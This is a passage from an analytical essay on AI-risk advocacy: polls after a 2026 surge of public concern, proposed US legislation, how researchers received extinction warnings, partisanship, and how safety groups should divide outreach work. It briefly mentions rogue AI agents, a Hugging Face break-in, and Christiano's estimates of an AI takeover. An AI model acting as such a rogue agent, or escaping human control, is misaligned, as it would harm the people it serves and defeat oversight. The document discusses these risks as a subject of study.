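The timing makes that hard to establish. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei published an essay in favour of a slowdown soon afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed people inside the companies, and Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter in which employees of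 the leading AI companies asked governments to help them slow down. Some of the insiders' warnings were therefore partly a result of the break-in, so nobody can neatly separate the effects of the two.

Several polls that month asked about AI. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. A few days later, respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human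 survival.

These numbers measure belief after the surge, and there is no good baseline from just before it. The Argument's 27% in June came from a different question, so it shouldn't be compared with the Politico poll. Where pollsters did repeat a question, little had changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, down two points from March, which is well within the margin of error. Gallup's figure stayed at 1%. By October the surge had drawn a great deal of attention but had not visibly raised AI's priority among American voters.

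The surge may have affected beliefs about extinction but not those about daily life. Even if it did, it could have either persuaded people or reminded them of what they already thought. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), although the news had carried many stories about rogue agents.

Of the three possible causes, the book is the least likely to have set off the surge, because it had already been on sale for a year. Even MIRI's announcement that "the global conversation on AI has begun" opens with Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the rogue AI incidents. But the book may have mattered earlier, by giving journalists and legislators an explanation they could use when the news came. Judging by the focus groups, the Hugging Face incident probably made the danger believable, but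 it did not attract enough attention on its own, since most participants still had not heard of it weeks later. Coxon and the executives attracted that attention. Other accounts would also fit the evidence, but an experiment could test part of this one by telling one random group about the incident and another about Coxon, then asking both about their beliefs and voting priorities.

### From concern to law

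By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

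The proposals followed a rise in public concern, but that concern did not necessarily cause them. Trahan had already worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on an earlier draft, which they released in June. According to LawAI (2026), she wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity moved her to support it. She gave that reason, which was about the technology, months before Coxon resigned.

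Other bills came too soon after events for public pressure to have built up. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The same day, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to test models before release, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). It was part of a package that also covered data centres and help for displaced workers, which would have taken more than a day to draft. Two days later, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as The Framework (2026) reports. The incident may well have sped up these bills. But voters already wanted an off switch in June, before the incident, and most of Engagious's participants still did not know about the break-in in August, so they can hardly have pressed Congress about it in July.

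The best candidate for a visible effect of public campaigning is a narrower change, in how one legislator's bill treated state AI laws. The June draft would have overridden those laws, a step only 16% of voters supported in the AI Policy Institute poll. That same week, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began running advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose the override, ArcaMax reported. By December, Trahan had a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would leave stronger state laws in place, which was a move in the direction the group wanted.

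Even here there are other explanations. Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI had said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Trahan may have been influenced more by her colleagues than by the advertisements, and without Obernolte on the bill she had less reason to offer Republicans a concession. If her office's call log showed that calls about state laws rose when the advertisements began, and her staff discussed changing the text before her colleagues objected, that would be good evidence that the campaign contributed to the result.

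Elsewhere governments have done more, though not obviously because of worry about extinction. Illinois's legislature passed a safety bill for the most advanced models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes how states kept enacting AI laws while the Trump administration concentrated on winning the race with China. The president signed an executive order on evaluating advanced models before their release, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports, but participation is voluntary for companies.

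Voters who worry about AI mostly mention jobs, children and data centres. Warner's package covers similar concerns, but the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals are mainly about testing dangerous models, as AI safety specialists have been asking for. Public concern may have made legislators willing to act, while they relied on briefings for the content of the bills. If so, campaigners helped bring the bills about but had very little influence on their text.

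A campaign could learn much more about its effect by choosing its targets at random. Suppose it picks 100 undecided members of the House, organises calls and meetings in 50 of their districts, and leaves the other 50 alone. If 15 members in the first group and 5 in the second later sponsor a bill, chance is an unlikely explanation. Events such as Coxon's resignation would not bias the comparison, because both groups would hear about them. Few campaigns can afford to cover 100 districts, so one with money for 50 loses little by choosing them at random. A campaign that could cover all 100 would have to ignore half of the legislators it wanted to persuade, which would be hard to accept for people who think there are only a few years left.

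## Does a message for one audience hurt or help with the other?

Researchers read the same newspapers as everyone else, so they also see campaigns aimed at voters. Voters also hear what researchers tell one another, usually through journalists. Anyone who addresses one audience therefore has to think about the other.

Advocates fear that researchers who first hear about AI risk from an alarmed celebrity will dismiss it as unserious and won't reconsider it later. MIRI accepted that it might lose some respectability by giving blunt warnings. Advocates also fear that a public argument will become partisan, giving about half of all legislators a reason to oppose whatever the campaigners want. But a message for one audience may also help with the other. A minister can't easily dismiss a warning from a famous researcher, and a student can more easily propose a thesis on a subject that is in the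 news.

### Musk and Hawking in 2014 and 2015

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end humanity. Elon Musk had also spoken of a possible "dangerous outcome", according to ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*. Neither man did AI research, and journalists soon asked AI researchers about the warnings.

Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google and was working for the Chinese search company Baidu when Splinter interviewed him for *The case against killer robots*. He saw no realistic path from his own work to the outcomes being described, and said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, his explanation is that the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away and he did not know how to work on it productively.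 He repeated the comparison in 2016 and was more worried about unemployment (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

Other researchers took the warnings more seriously. According to people in the same thread, Jürgen Schmidhuber expected advanced AIs to be indifferent to people, if not hostile. LeCun agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, but he thought it was not near, and that people should discuss the risk without acting on it yet.

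Ng was rejecting a claim that Bostrom had not made, since the machines Bostrom described do harm without turning evil. LeCun argued that year that nobody had a reason to build a survival instinct into a machine, which overlooks the argument that a machine with a goal would have a reason to preserve itself even without one. The publicity may have spread a version of the argument that researchers could easily dismiss, but it probably didn't cause the misunderstanding, because Muehlhauser had found AI researchers unfamiliar with the argument before Musk or Hawking said anything about it.

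By December 2015 the subject had reached a symposium at a major machine learning conference, described in *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015). Ng now compared the worry to fretting about travel to Alpha Centauri, but was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI. Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and wanted to start preparing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that people should prepare, and not only for human-level AI. Conn concluded that the panellists disagreed mostly about when to start safety research, not whether to do it. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had spent the year promoting that research.

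Funding for the subject increased. Musk, one of the celebrities who had exasperated Ng, paid for the institute's first grants, which made it easier for academics to work on safety. A new centre for studying the future of intelligence received $15 million. The effect on what researchers published was much smaller. In Silva's count, safety was still a tiny share of conference papers in 2020. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 did not create a large academic field or prevent one from growing later, but nobody can say what safety's share of papers would have been without them.

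A bad first impression also needn't be permanent. One commenter in the 2015 thread listed Yoshua Bengio, along with LeCun and Ng, among the most outspoken people who thought AI risk was overhyped. In 2023, Bengio warned the US Senate about AI risk. He may be unusual, and it would be very hard to find researchers who were put off and never mentioned the subject again. Still, although people have feared a lasting loss of academic interest, nobody has shown that it happened.

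### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, avoided the complaint that celebrities didn't understand AI by collecting signatures from people who did. Its May 2023 statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. According to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and professors from Chinese universities. The Center specifically mentioned that Meta's leaders had not signed.

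TechYes reports that the organisers kept the statement to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signers. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, it did not say what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. Altman had criticised an earlier letter, which asked for a six-month pause, because it lacked technical detail about where to pause. Fortune (2023) pointed out that 22 words could hardly contain more detail. But unlike the pause letter, the new statement did not ask Altman to stop anything, so people who planned to build superintelligence and people who wanted to ban it could both sign.

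The statement gave officials a reason to take extinction seriously without suggesting a policy. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess risks in public, reports that the risk came up at the White House, in Downing Street and from the president's lectern in the European Parliament in the months before the Bletchley Park summit that November. The statement can't be credited with all of this, because the pause letter and Hinton's resignation came in the same few months. But campaigners have continued to rely on experts' names, as ControlAI did with British parliamentarians.

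Famous names seem to work less well on the public, judging by AI Impacts' experiment and Engagious's focus groups. The evidence that respected researchers make a warning more credible is therefore stronger when the audience is legislators than when it is voters.

Some academics were hostile. LeCun had recently tweeted that AI researchers most often react to prophecies of doom by "face palming". AI Impacts' survey later that year suggests that he was overgeneralising, although people can take a risk seriously and still dislike how others describe it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the signers to villains in *Scooby-Doo* who invent a monster to hide what they are really doing (Goudarzi, 2023). The executives' signatures got the statement into more newspapers, but they also made critics like Bender suspicious of it.

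### Two warnings in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published another short statement, this one criticising the company, whose chief executive had signed the first. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and say that it is racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, has weakened its safety promises, and has lobbied for rules that suit it. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signers at first, and the organisers had more than 1,000 within a week.

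The 2023 statement got its authority mostly from people who knew AI well. The new statement's signatories include the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, but also the psychologist Steven Pinker, the jurist Laurence Tribe and Nobel laureates in economics and physics. They even include Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI should advance faster, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Readers can check some of the charges. In February, for example, Anthropic did drop a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. But Verdon and someone who wants a global halt can agree that Anthropic is untrustworthy while disagreeing about what should happen next, so this statement too got broad support partly by leaving out a remedy.

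It had no visible effect on investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest share offering ever. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* suggests it had another purpose, to end a "halo effect" that protects the company from criticism by AI safety groups. The newsletter calls Anthropic's leaders roughly the sole funder of these groups. This is an exaggeration, since Coefficient Giving is also among the largest donors, but a researcher who hopes for a grant or job from either may well hesitate to sign.

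Nine days earlier, Paul Christiano had begun the Hinton Lectures, three evenings of public talks in Toronto. Hinton and his partners started the series in 2024 to demystify AI for the public, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025). Unlike Hawking, Christiano had spent years working on AI and had helped invent the method that made ChatGPT possible, so nobody could answer him by saying he didn't know how the systems worked.

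In the transcript of *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) opens with the claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He immediately adds that there is no model or comparable event from which to derive a number, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. His own estimate was roughly a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he did not expect them to do so. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. "High risk" and 15% may describe the same belief, since most people would call a 15% chance of disaster high, but listeners who heard only "high risk" may have imagined a much larger number.

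The warning then spread quickly. On Monday Christiano spoke of meaningful risk within six to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that on Tuesday he said six to 18 months. On Wednesday Hinton said he had been telling people AI might become smarter than us within ten years, but that Christiano "sort of says, this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". He planned to pass this on in a briefing to the 27 leaders of the European Union in Dublin on Friday, though they were meeting mostly to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

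This shows both how useful a respected researcher can be and how much of a message can be lost as it is passed on. Christiano's warning went from a lecture hall to a summit's programme in four days, which few campaigners could manage. But Christiano had described a takeover as possible within the period discussed, while Hinton's "stuff" could mean either a takeover or just AI that is smarter than people. The remark that every number was subjective was left out.

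### Academics who objected

Several academics objected to the warnings of 2026, for different reasons. In *Will AI kill us all* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible and foresees a moralising movement like climate activism. He accepts that many recent AI-generated proofs are correct, but does not think this kind of success leads to machines that invent new concepts or improve themselves without help. A gentler message would not have resolved this disagreement, because it is about AI itself.

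In 2015 Marcus had wanted people to prepare, but by 2026 he was one of the sharpest critics. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon revealed something important about how people at the leading companies think. But he argues that nobody has explained how machines would kill everyone, and that a decade of such talk has mainly made the companies richer, because investors take it to mean that the technology is extremely powerful. He doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons, such as the companies' sales. His argument does have some historical support, since Conn counted the founding of OpenAI among the gains for AI safety in 2015.

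Others distrust the motive. In Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that Anthropic scares the public, which gives it leverage to get regulations in its favour. LeCun had made a similar charge in 2025, saying that companies like Anthropic used fear to shut out freely available models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. This suspicion is harder to apply to Coxon, who gave up his job, or to Hinton, who left Google.

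These critics are prominent but may not be typical. Most respondents to the Cybernews survey of October 2026 still found a major risk from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible. Fewer would probably have said so if the September alarm had made most researchers dismiss the subject, though nobody asked the same people before the alarm.

### Has AI risk become partisan?

The partisan split in American opinion about AI has changed over the past five years. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks responses to one question since 2021. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) asked about threats to humanity, while a later poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered extinction. The Politico poll that The Blaze reported groups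 people by their 2024 vote instead of by party.

| Question | Date | Democrats or left | Republicans or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| The same | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| The same | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| The same | 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity (Eichen and colleagues) | April 2025 | 60% | 53% |
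| Pause AI development (The Blaze) | September 2026 | 58% | 44% |
| High risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH) | October 2026 | 40% | 24% |

Only the first four rows use the same question. They show a real reversal, from Republicans being 14 points more worried than Democrats to Democrats being seven points more worried. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change. Answers to YouGov's repeated question about AI ending the human race show a similar divergence.

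Campaigns about extinction probably did not cause most of this reversal. Pew asked its latest question in June 2026, before Coxon resigned, and most of the change had happened by June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. A simpler explanation is that people worry more about a new technology when the other party is in power. Republicans were more worried under President Biden, and Democrats have been more worried since President Trump returned to office. In a 2025 survey, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

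Neither party is closely identified with AI policy yet. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party about AI policy in July 2026, compared with no more than 33% on any of the 11 other issues in the survey. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, want the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for regulating AI after accounting for age, income, ideology and other traits.

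Politicians could still change this. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Trump's adviser David Sacks had earlier accused an Anthropic co-founder of "fear-mongering" to win favourable rules, though Albergotti thinks the company's leaders are sincere. In *AI #189*, the blogger thezvi, who sympathises with AI safety groups, says he believes their opponents now attack the people involved, especially effective altruists, so that others will reject the cause because of who supports it.

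The word "doomer" makes this easier, but it is not exclusive to either party. Marcus uses it, and so does the journalist Kat Tenbarge, whose *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) presents the alarm as a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Marcus applies it to Bostrom, Coxon, Yudkowsky and the organisers of the pause letter, who disagree about how likely disaster is and what to do about it. A reader who knows only the label can't tell someone who puts the risk at 10% from someone who puts it at 90%. Whether the label changes anyone's opinion is unknown. A pollster could test this by attributing the same warning to "an AI researcher" for half of the respondents and to "an AI doomer" for the rest.

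### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the 2023 statement said it drew attention away from biased algorithms, stolen data and exploited workers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that considering only present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

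In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines on one subject, either AI wiping out humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that they would differ only in subject. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

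Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reduce their rating of AI's ability to cause present harms, and in the first experiment it raised that rating too, by 0.18. One result, from the second experiment, supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, those who had read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

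This is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not make people care less about present harms, at least in the first few minutes afterward. Polls taken after a month of news about extinction are consistent with this. In October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

However, people can give two problems high ratings at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. In September 2026, Sarah Shoker, a Berkeley fellow who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that the companies were talking about extinction again while people paid less attention to AI weapons that already kill, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The experiments can't settle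 whether she is right. The main bills in Congress are mostly about testing dangerous models, which is what one would expect if she is, although legislators may simply find that subject easier to agree on. Counting hearings and bills on surveillance, weapons and discrimination before and after each wave of extinction warnings could test her complaint.

Extinction risk and computer security have also become harder to separate. The attack on Hugging Face was an ordinary crime with a real victim, but Coxon also saw it as a sign of worse to come. People who fear extinction and people who fear hackers can both ask for better security. In Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the security researcher Artem Dinaburg admits that alignment looks harder than his own work, but thinks improving security may be the more attainable place to start.

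### Different messages, same beliefs

A speaker can honestly begin with different things for different audiences. A reasonable test for any pair of messages is whether the speaker would be embarrassed if one audience overheard what the other was told. Hobbhahn and Steinhardt, who both advised leading with technical problems when talking to academics, would not have been embarrassed if a legislator had overheard. But a speaker can fail the test without saying anything false. A professor who joins a project on self-driving cars, and later learns that its organiser cares only about superintelligence, may feel tricked even if every claim about cars was true.

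Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. Within three days of his resignation, eight other current and former employees of AI companies had publicly voiced similar worries, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*. This is some of the best evidence that public attention makes it easier for researchers to speak. But these employees already believed that AI was dangerous, so it isn't evidence that attention persuades skeptics.

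The Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose leaders warn the public about self-improving AI while describing it to investors as a competitive advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's filing before its share offering described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The same process could be both profitable and dangerous, so a company can make both claims honestly if it tells each audience about both the advantage and the danger. Tegmark's point about Anthropic's conduct is stronger, because people reasonably doubt a warning from someone who seems to be ignoring it.

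Short statements have a different problem. Even if everyone who signed the 2023 sentence meant it, a reader could wrongly suppose that they agreed about what to do. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking each signer to add a line about the policy they favour, though they would probably get fewer signatures. Speakers can also put their uncertainty into the sentence that people are most likely to repeat. If Christiano had opened with a guess of 15%, or whatever his number was by November, Hinton might have repeated that number in Dublin.

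## Who should do which outreach as more groups work on safety

A professor, a company researcher and a campaigner can all give the same warning, but each gives up something different to do it. Dividing the work gets harder as more groups join, because the best use of one group's time depends on what the others are doing.

### A worked example

Suppose an institute and a university group both want to reduce AI risk. (The numbers here are invented.) In a month, the institute can produce 4 research results or recruit 2 researchers to the field, while the university group can produce 5 results or recruit 10 researchers. The institute can still contribute, even though the university group is better at both.

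The group that gives up less research per recruit should do the recruiting. The institute gives up 4 results to recruit 2 people, or 2 results per recruit. The university gives up 5 results to recruit 10 people, or half a result per recruit. The university should therefore recruit and the institute should do research, even though the institute's research is slower. If each group splits its month equally between the two jobs, together they produce 4.5 results and 6 recruits. If the institute only does research and the university spends 60% of its month recruiting and the rest on research, they still get 6 recruits but produce 6 results.

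This can change. The university will probably start with the people who are easiest to interest, and it will eventually run out of them. If it then recruits only 2 people a month, it gives up 2.5 results for each one, and the institute should start recruiting, provided it can reach different people. If both rely on the same contacts, the institute will find recruiting harder too.

Suppose instead that the university still has plenty of contacts, but interest in AI risk rises and the institute can recruit 4 people a month. The institute now gives up 1 result for each recruit. The university still gives up less per recruit, so it should recruit first. Once its staff are recruiting full-time, the institute should recruit too, as long as a recruit is worth more than 1 result.

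| Situation | University's cost per recruit | Institute's cost per recruit | Who should find the next recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 results | 2 results | The university |
| The university has used up its easy contacts | 2.5 results | 2 results | The institute, if it reaches different people |
| Interest has risen and the university is fully occupied | 0.5 results | 1 result | The institute, if a recruit is worth more than 1 result |

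The value of a recruit depends on how much time is left before AI overtakes human researchers. If one recruit in five stays in the field, and each of those produces one result a year for five years, the average recruit produces one result. If AI overtakes human researchers after three years, the average falls to 0.6, and the institute should go back to its own research.

### MIRI's reasons in 2013

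When MIRI reduced its public outreach in 2013, it doubted that more outreach would add much and thought that Oxford and Cambridge could do it with a prestige MIRI lacked. It pointed to the press coverage the Cambridge centre received in November 2012, even though the centre was only beginning its outreach.

The prestige of Oxford and Cambridge is a reason to think they were better at outreach, but not that they gave up less to do it. Bostrom was at Oxford, writing *Superintelligence*, and MIRI itself thought that very few people could do good research on AI strategy. The field might therefore have lost more when Bostrom spent a week with journalists than when almost anyone else did.

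MIRI had a better argument, which was that it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research because its workshops had made it a hub for the subject. If MIRI was better at research and Oxford was better at outreach, each should have done what it was better at, and they could decide this without calculating a cost per recruit.

But this assumes that MIRI's research was worth as much as whatever Oxford would have given up. Steinhardt, for one, doubted that MIRI was working on the right problems. Suppose that in the worked example each of the institute's results is worth only a quarter as much as one of the university's. The 2 results the institute gives up for a recruit are then worth half a university result. The university gives up the same amount for a recruit, so the institute no longer has a comparative advantage in research. People who expected little from MIRI's mathematics therefore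 had a reason to want more outreach from MIRI. Its turn to communications in 2024 is likewise easier to understand given its own pessimism about research.

MIRI also stopped putting much effort into written explanations of AI risk, although it considered its existing ones highly useful. Thousands of people had read them on its website, and it sent them to dozens of new contacts every month. But Bostrom's book and a long survey article by two other researchers were forthcoming, and MIRI doubted that the further explanations it could easily pay for would add much. This was sensible, because a clear explanation can be extremely valuable when it is the first on its subject but may add little once there are several.

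MIRI's argument from prestige works better for some audiences than for others. A journalist will probably reply to a letter from Oxford, but Oxford had no obvious way to reach the programmers who discovered MIRI through a Harry Potter novel. MIRI needed to compare costs separately for each audience, and it did something like this, since it planned more indirect outreach for 2014.

### From 2014 to 2016

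A group also has to guess what other groups will do. In 2016, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that MIRI had been less sure in 2014 and 2015 whether anyone else would appear to meet the growing need for outreach.

Soares was just as unsure when he answered questions online in June 2015, ten days after becoming MIRI's director. He thought that in five years the interest in AI risk might have proved a fad, or the field might be receiving billions of dollars. MIRI had three researchers at the time and expected a fourth in August. Soares planned to engage more with mainstream academics, partly because he had opportunities that Muehlhauser had not had a year earlier. In terms of the worked example, recruiting had become easier for the institute.

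Suppose that the institute gives up 2 results to gain a recruit, who is worth 3 results if nobody else is recruiting but only 1 if other groups are. If there is a 50% chance that other groups will recruit, a recruit is worth 2 results on average, so the institute neither gains nor loses. It still has a reason to do some outreach, because it can expand a small programme if no other groups appear, but would have to start again if it had lost touch with its contacts.

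By 2016 other groups were working on AI safety. Bensinger said that academic outreach was needed more than before, because researchers were easier to interest, but that more people could now do it. OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford had researchers who cared about safety and were often better placed than MIRI to reach skeptics and newcomers. Bensinger called this a comparative advantage, which seems right. A Google researcher can bring up safety with a colleague over lunch and give up almost nothing, while someone from MIRI would have to arrange a visit.

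Bensinger guessed that MIRI was spending about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. He thought the total amount of outreach was probably rising while its share of MIRI's work fell, because the research team was growing. For example, an institute that goes from 30 hours of research and 10 of outreach a week to 90 and 15 does 50% more outreach, even though outreach falls from a quarter of its time to a seventh.

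MIRI had also changed its outreach, spending more time talking to AI groups and preparing research collaborations and less time spreading ideas among intellectuals and futurists. Bensinger thought the balance was probably close to the one MIRI had intended in 2013 to reach several years later. If so, it was partly luck, because MIRI could not have counted on help from OpenAI, which did not exist in 2013.

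### How many people do what

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, at around 70 organisations. Another 500 did non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, at 49 organisations. In 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The 2025 analysis estimates that technical staff are growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, there would be about 730 technical and 650 non-technical staff in 2026.

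These numbers are the author's rough, intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's website, LinkedIn pages and published work. Readers found one organisation listed twice and said Google DeepMind's safety team was larger than the 30 people in the dataset. Another reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and suggested the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the latest count. That may be too high, since some of the increase came from a change of method. The new method assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, which overstates the field's early size and understates its growth.

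The author did not count communications separately from policy. If the 500 non-technical staff had the same ratio as the earlier count of American governance groups, 3.6 researchers for every advocate, about 390 would be researchers and 110 would be advocates. This is a guess based on two rough counts, and some of the 500 probably do neither job.

Company staff are especially hard to count. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, so many of the 373 may not work on AI risk. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low. Anthropic said that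 all its key teams worked on safety, but none of the companies would supply its own figure. The 373 also overlap with the 600 technical staff, so the two numbers can't be added.

It is hard to tell whether 1,100 people are enough. One reader of the 2025 count compared them with the roughly 690,900 people in green jobs in Britain. The author replied that the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, while discovering the law of gravity took only one. More usefully, another reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, technical safety staff are becoming a smaller share of all AI researchers even as their number rises.

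### The work that growth leaves undone

More people working on safety will not automatically fill the gaps in outreach. Students tend to go where there are jobs, supervisors and chances to publish, and funders prefer projects they know how to judge. If ten donors consult the same list and all give to the project at the top, the second project gets nothing. Arkose, which talked to experienced machine learning researchers about safety, closed for lack of money in 2025 while the field was growing quickly.

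Groups can sometimes correct this themselves. Soares said that when donors asked MIRI in 2014 who needed money most, MIRI sent some of them to the Future of Humanity Institute, which had a larger funding gap. An institute's staff know its needs as well as almost anyone, but they have an obvious reason not to send donors elsewhere.

Which work is neglected also changes over time. In 2015 Soares called policy work and international coordination the most neglected part of reducing existential risk, but hundreds of people now work on policy. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political committees in favour of AI safety had become a major source of campaign money by October 2026. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes AI regulation and began with more than $100 million, had received no new donations in the previous quarter.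 A donor who supported political work in 2015 because almost nobody else did would need a different reason today.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* that most material on AI safety is written by insiders for other insiders, so policymakers, journalists and the public have too little that is clear and compelling. The charity also thinks the field needs people who can run events, hire staff and get reports to the right readers.

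In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin (2026) wants more people to hold the companies to account, including journalists who investigate them, experts who explain what they are doing wrong, and employees who object. He thinks a modest amount of this work has already achieved a remarkable amount. For example, after Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked and drew heavy criticism, the company quickly said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. But Wiblin did not expect the new wording to let states stop a company from training a dangerous model.

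On 30 November 2026, Rodriguez (2026), in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, wrote that most of the work was "badly understaffed" and that money was waiting for good projects. She passes on the advice of Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on short timelines. Zabel thinks most people should try to influence AI companies, work on policy that can move very fast, or do research that can pay off quickly. (Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of 80,000 Hours, where she works, and also funds some of the groups she recommends.)

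Zabel bases every priority on the assumption that there is little time. Someone who has a year and needs three months to change careers has nine useful months, and loses about 11% of them with each month of delay. This counts against slow kinds of recruitment, but not against hiring someone who could start next week.

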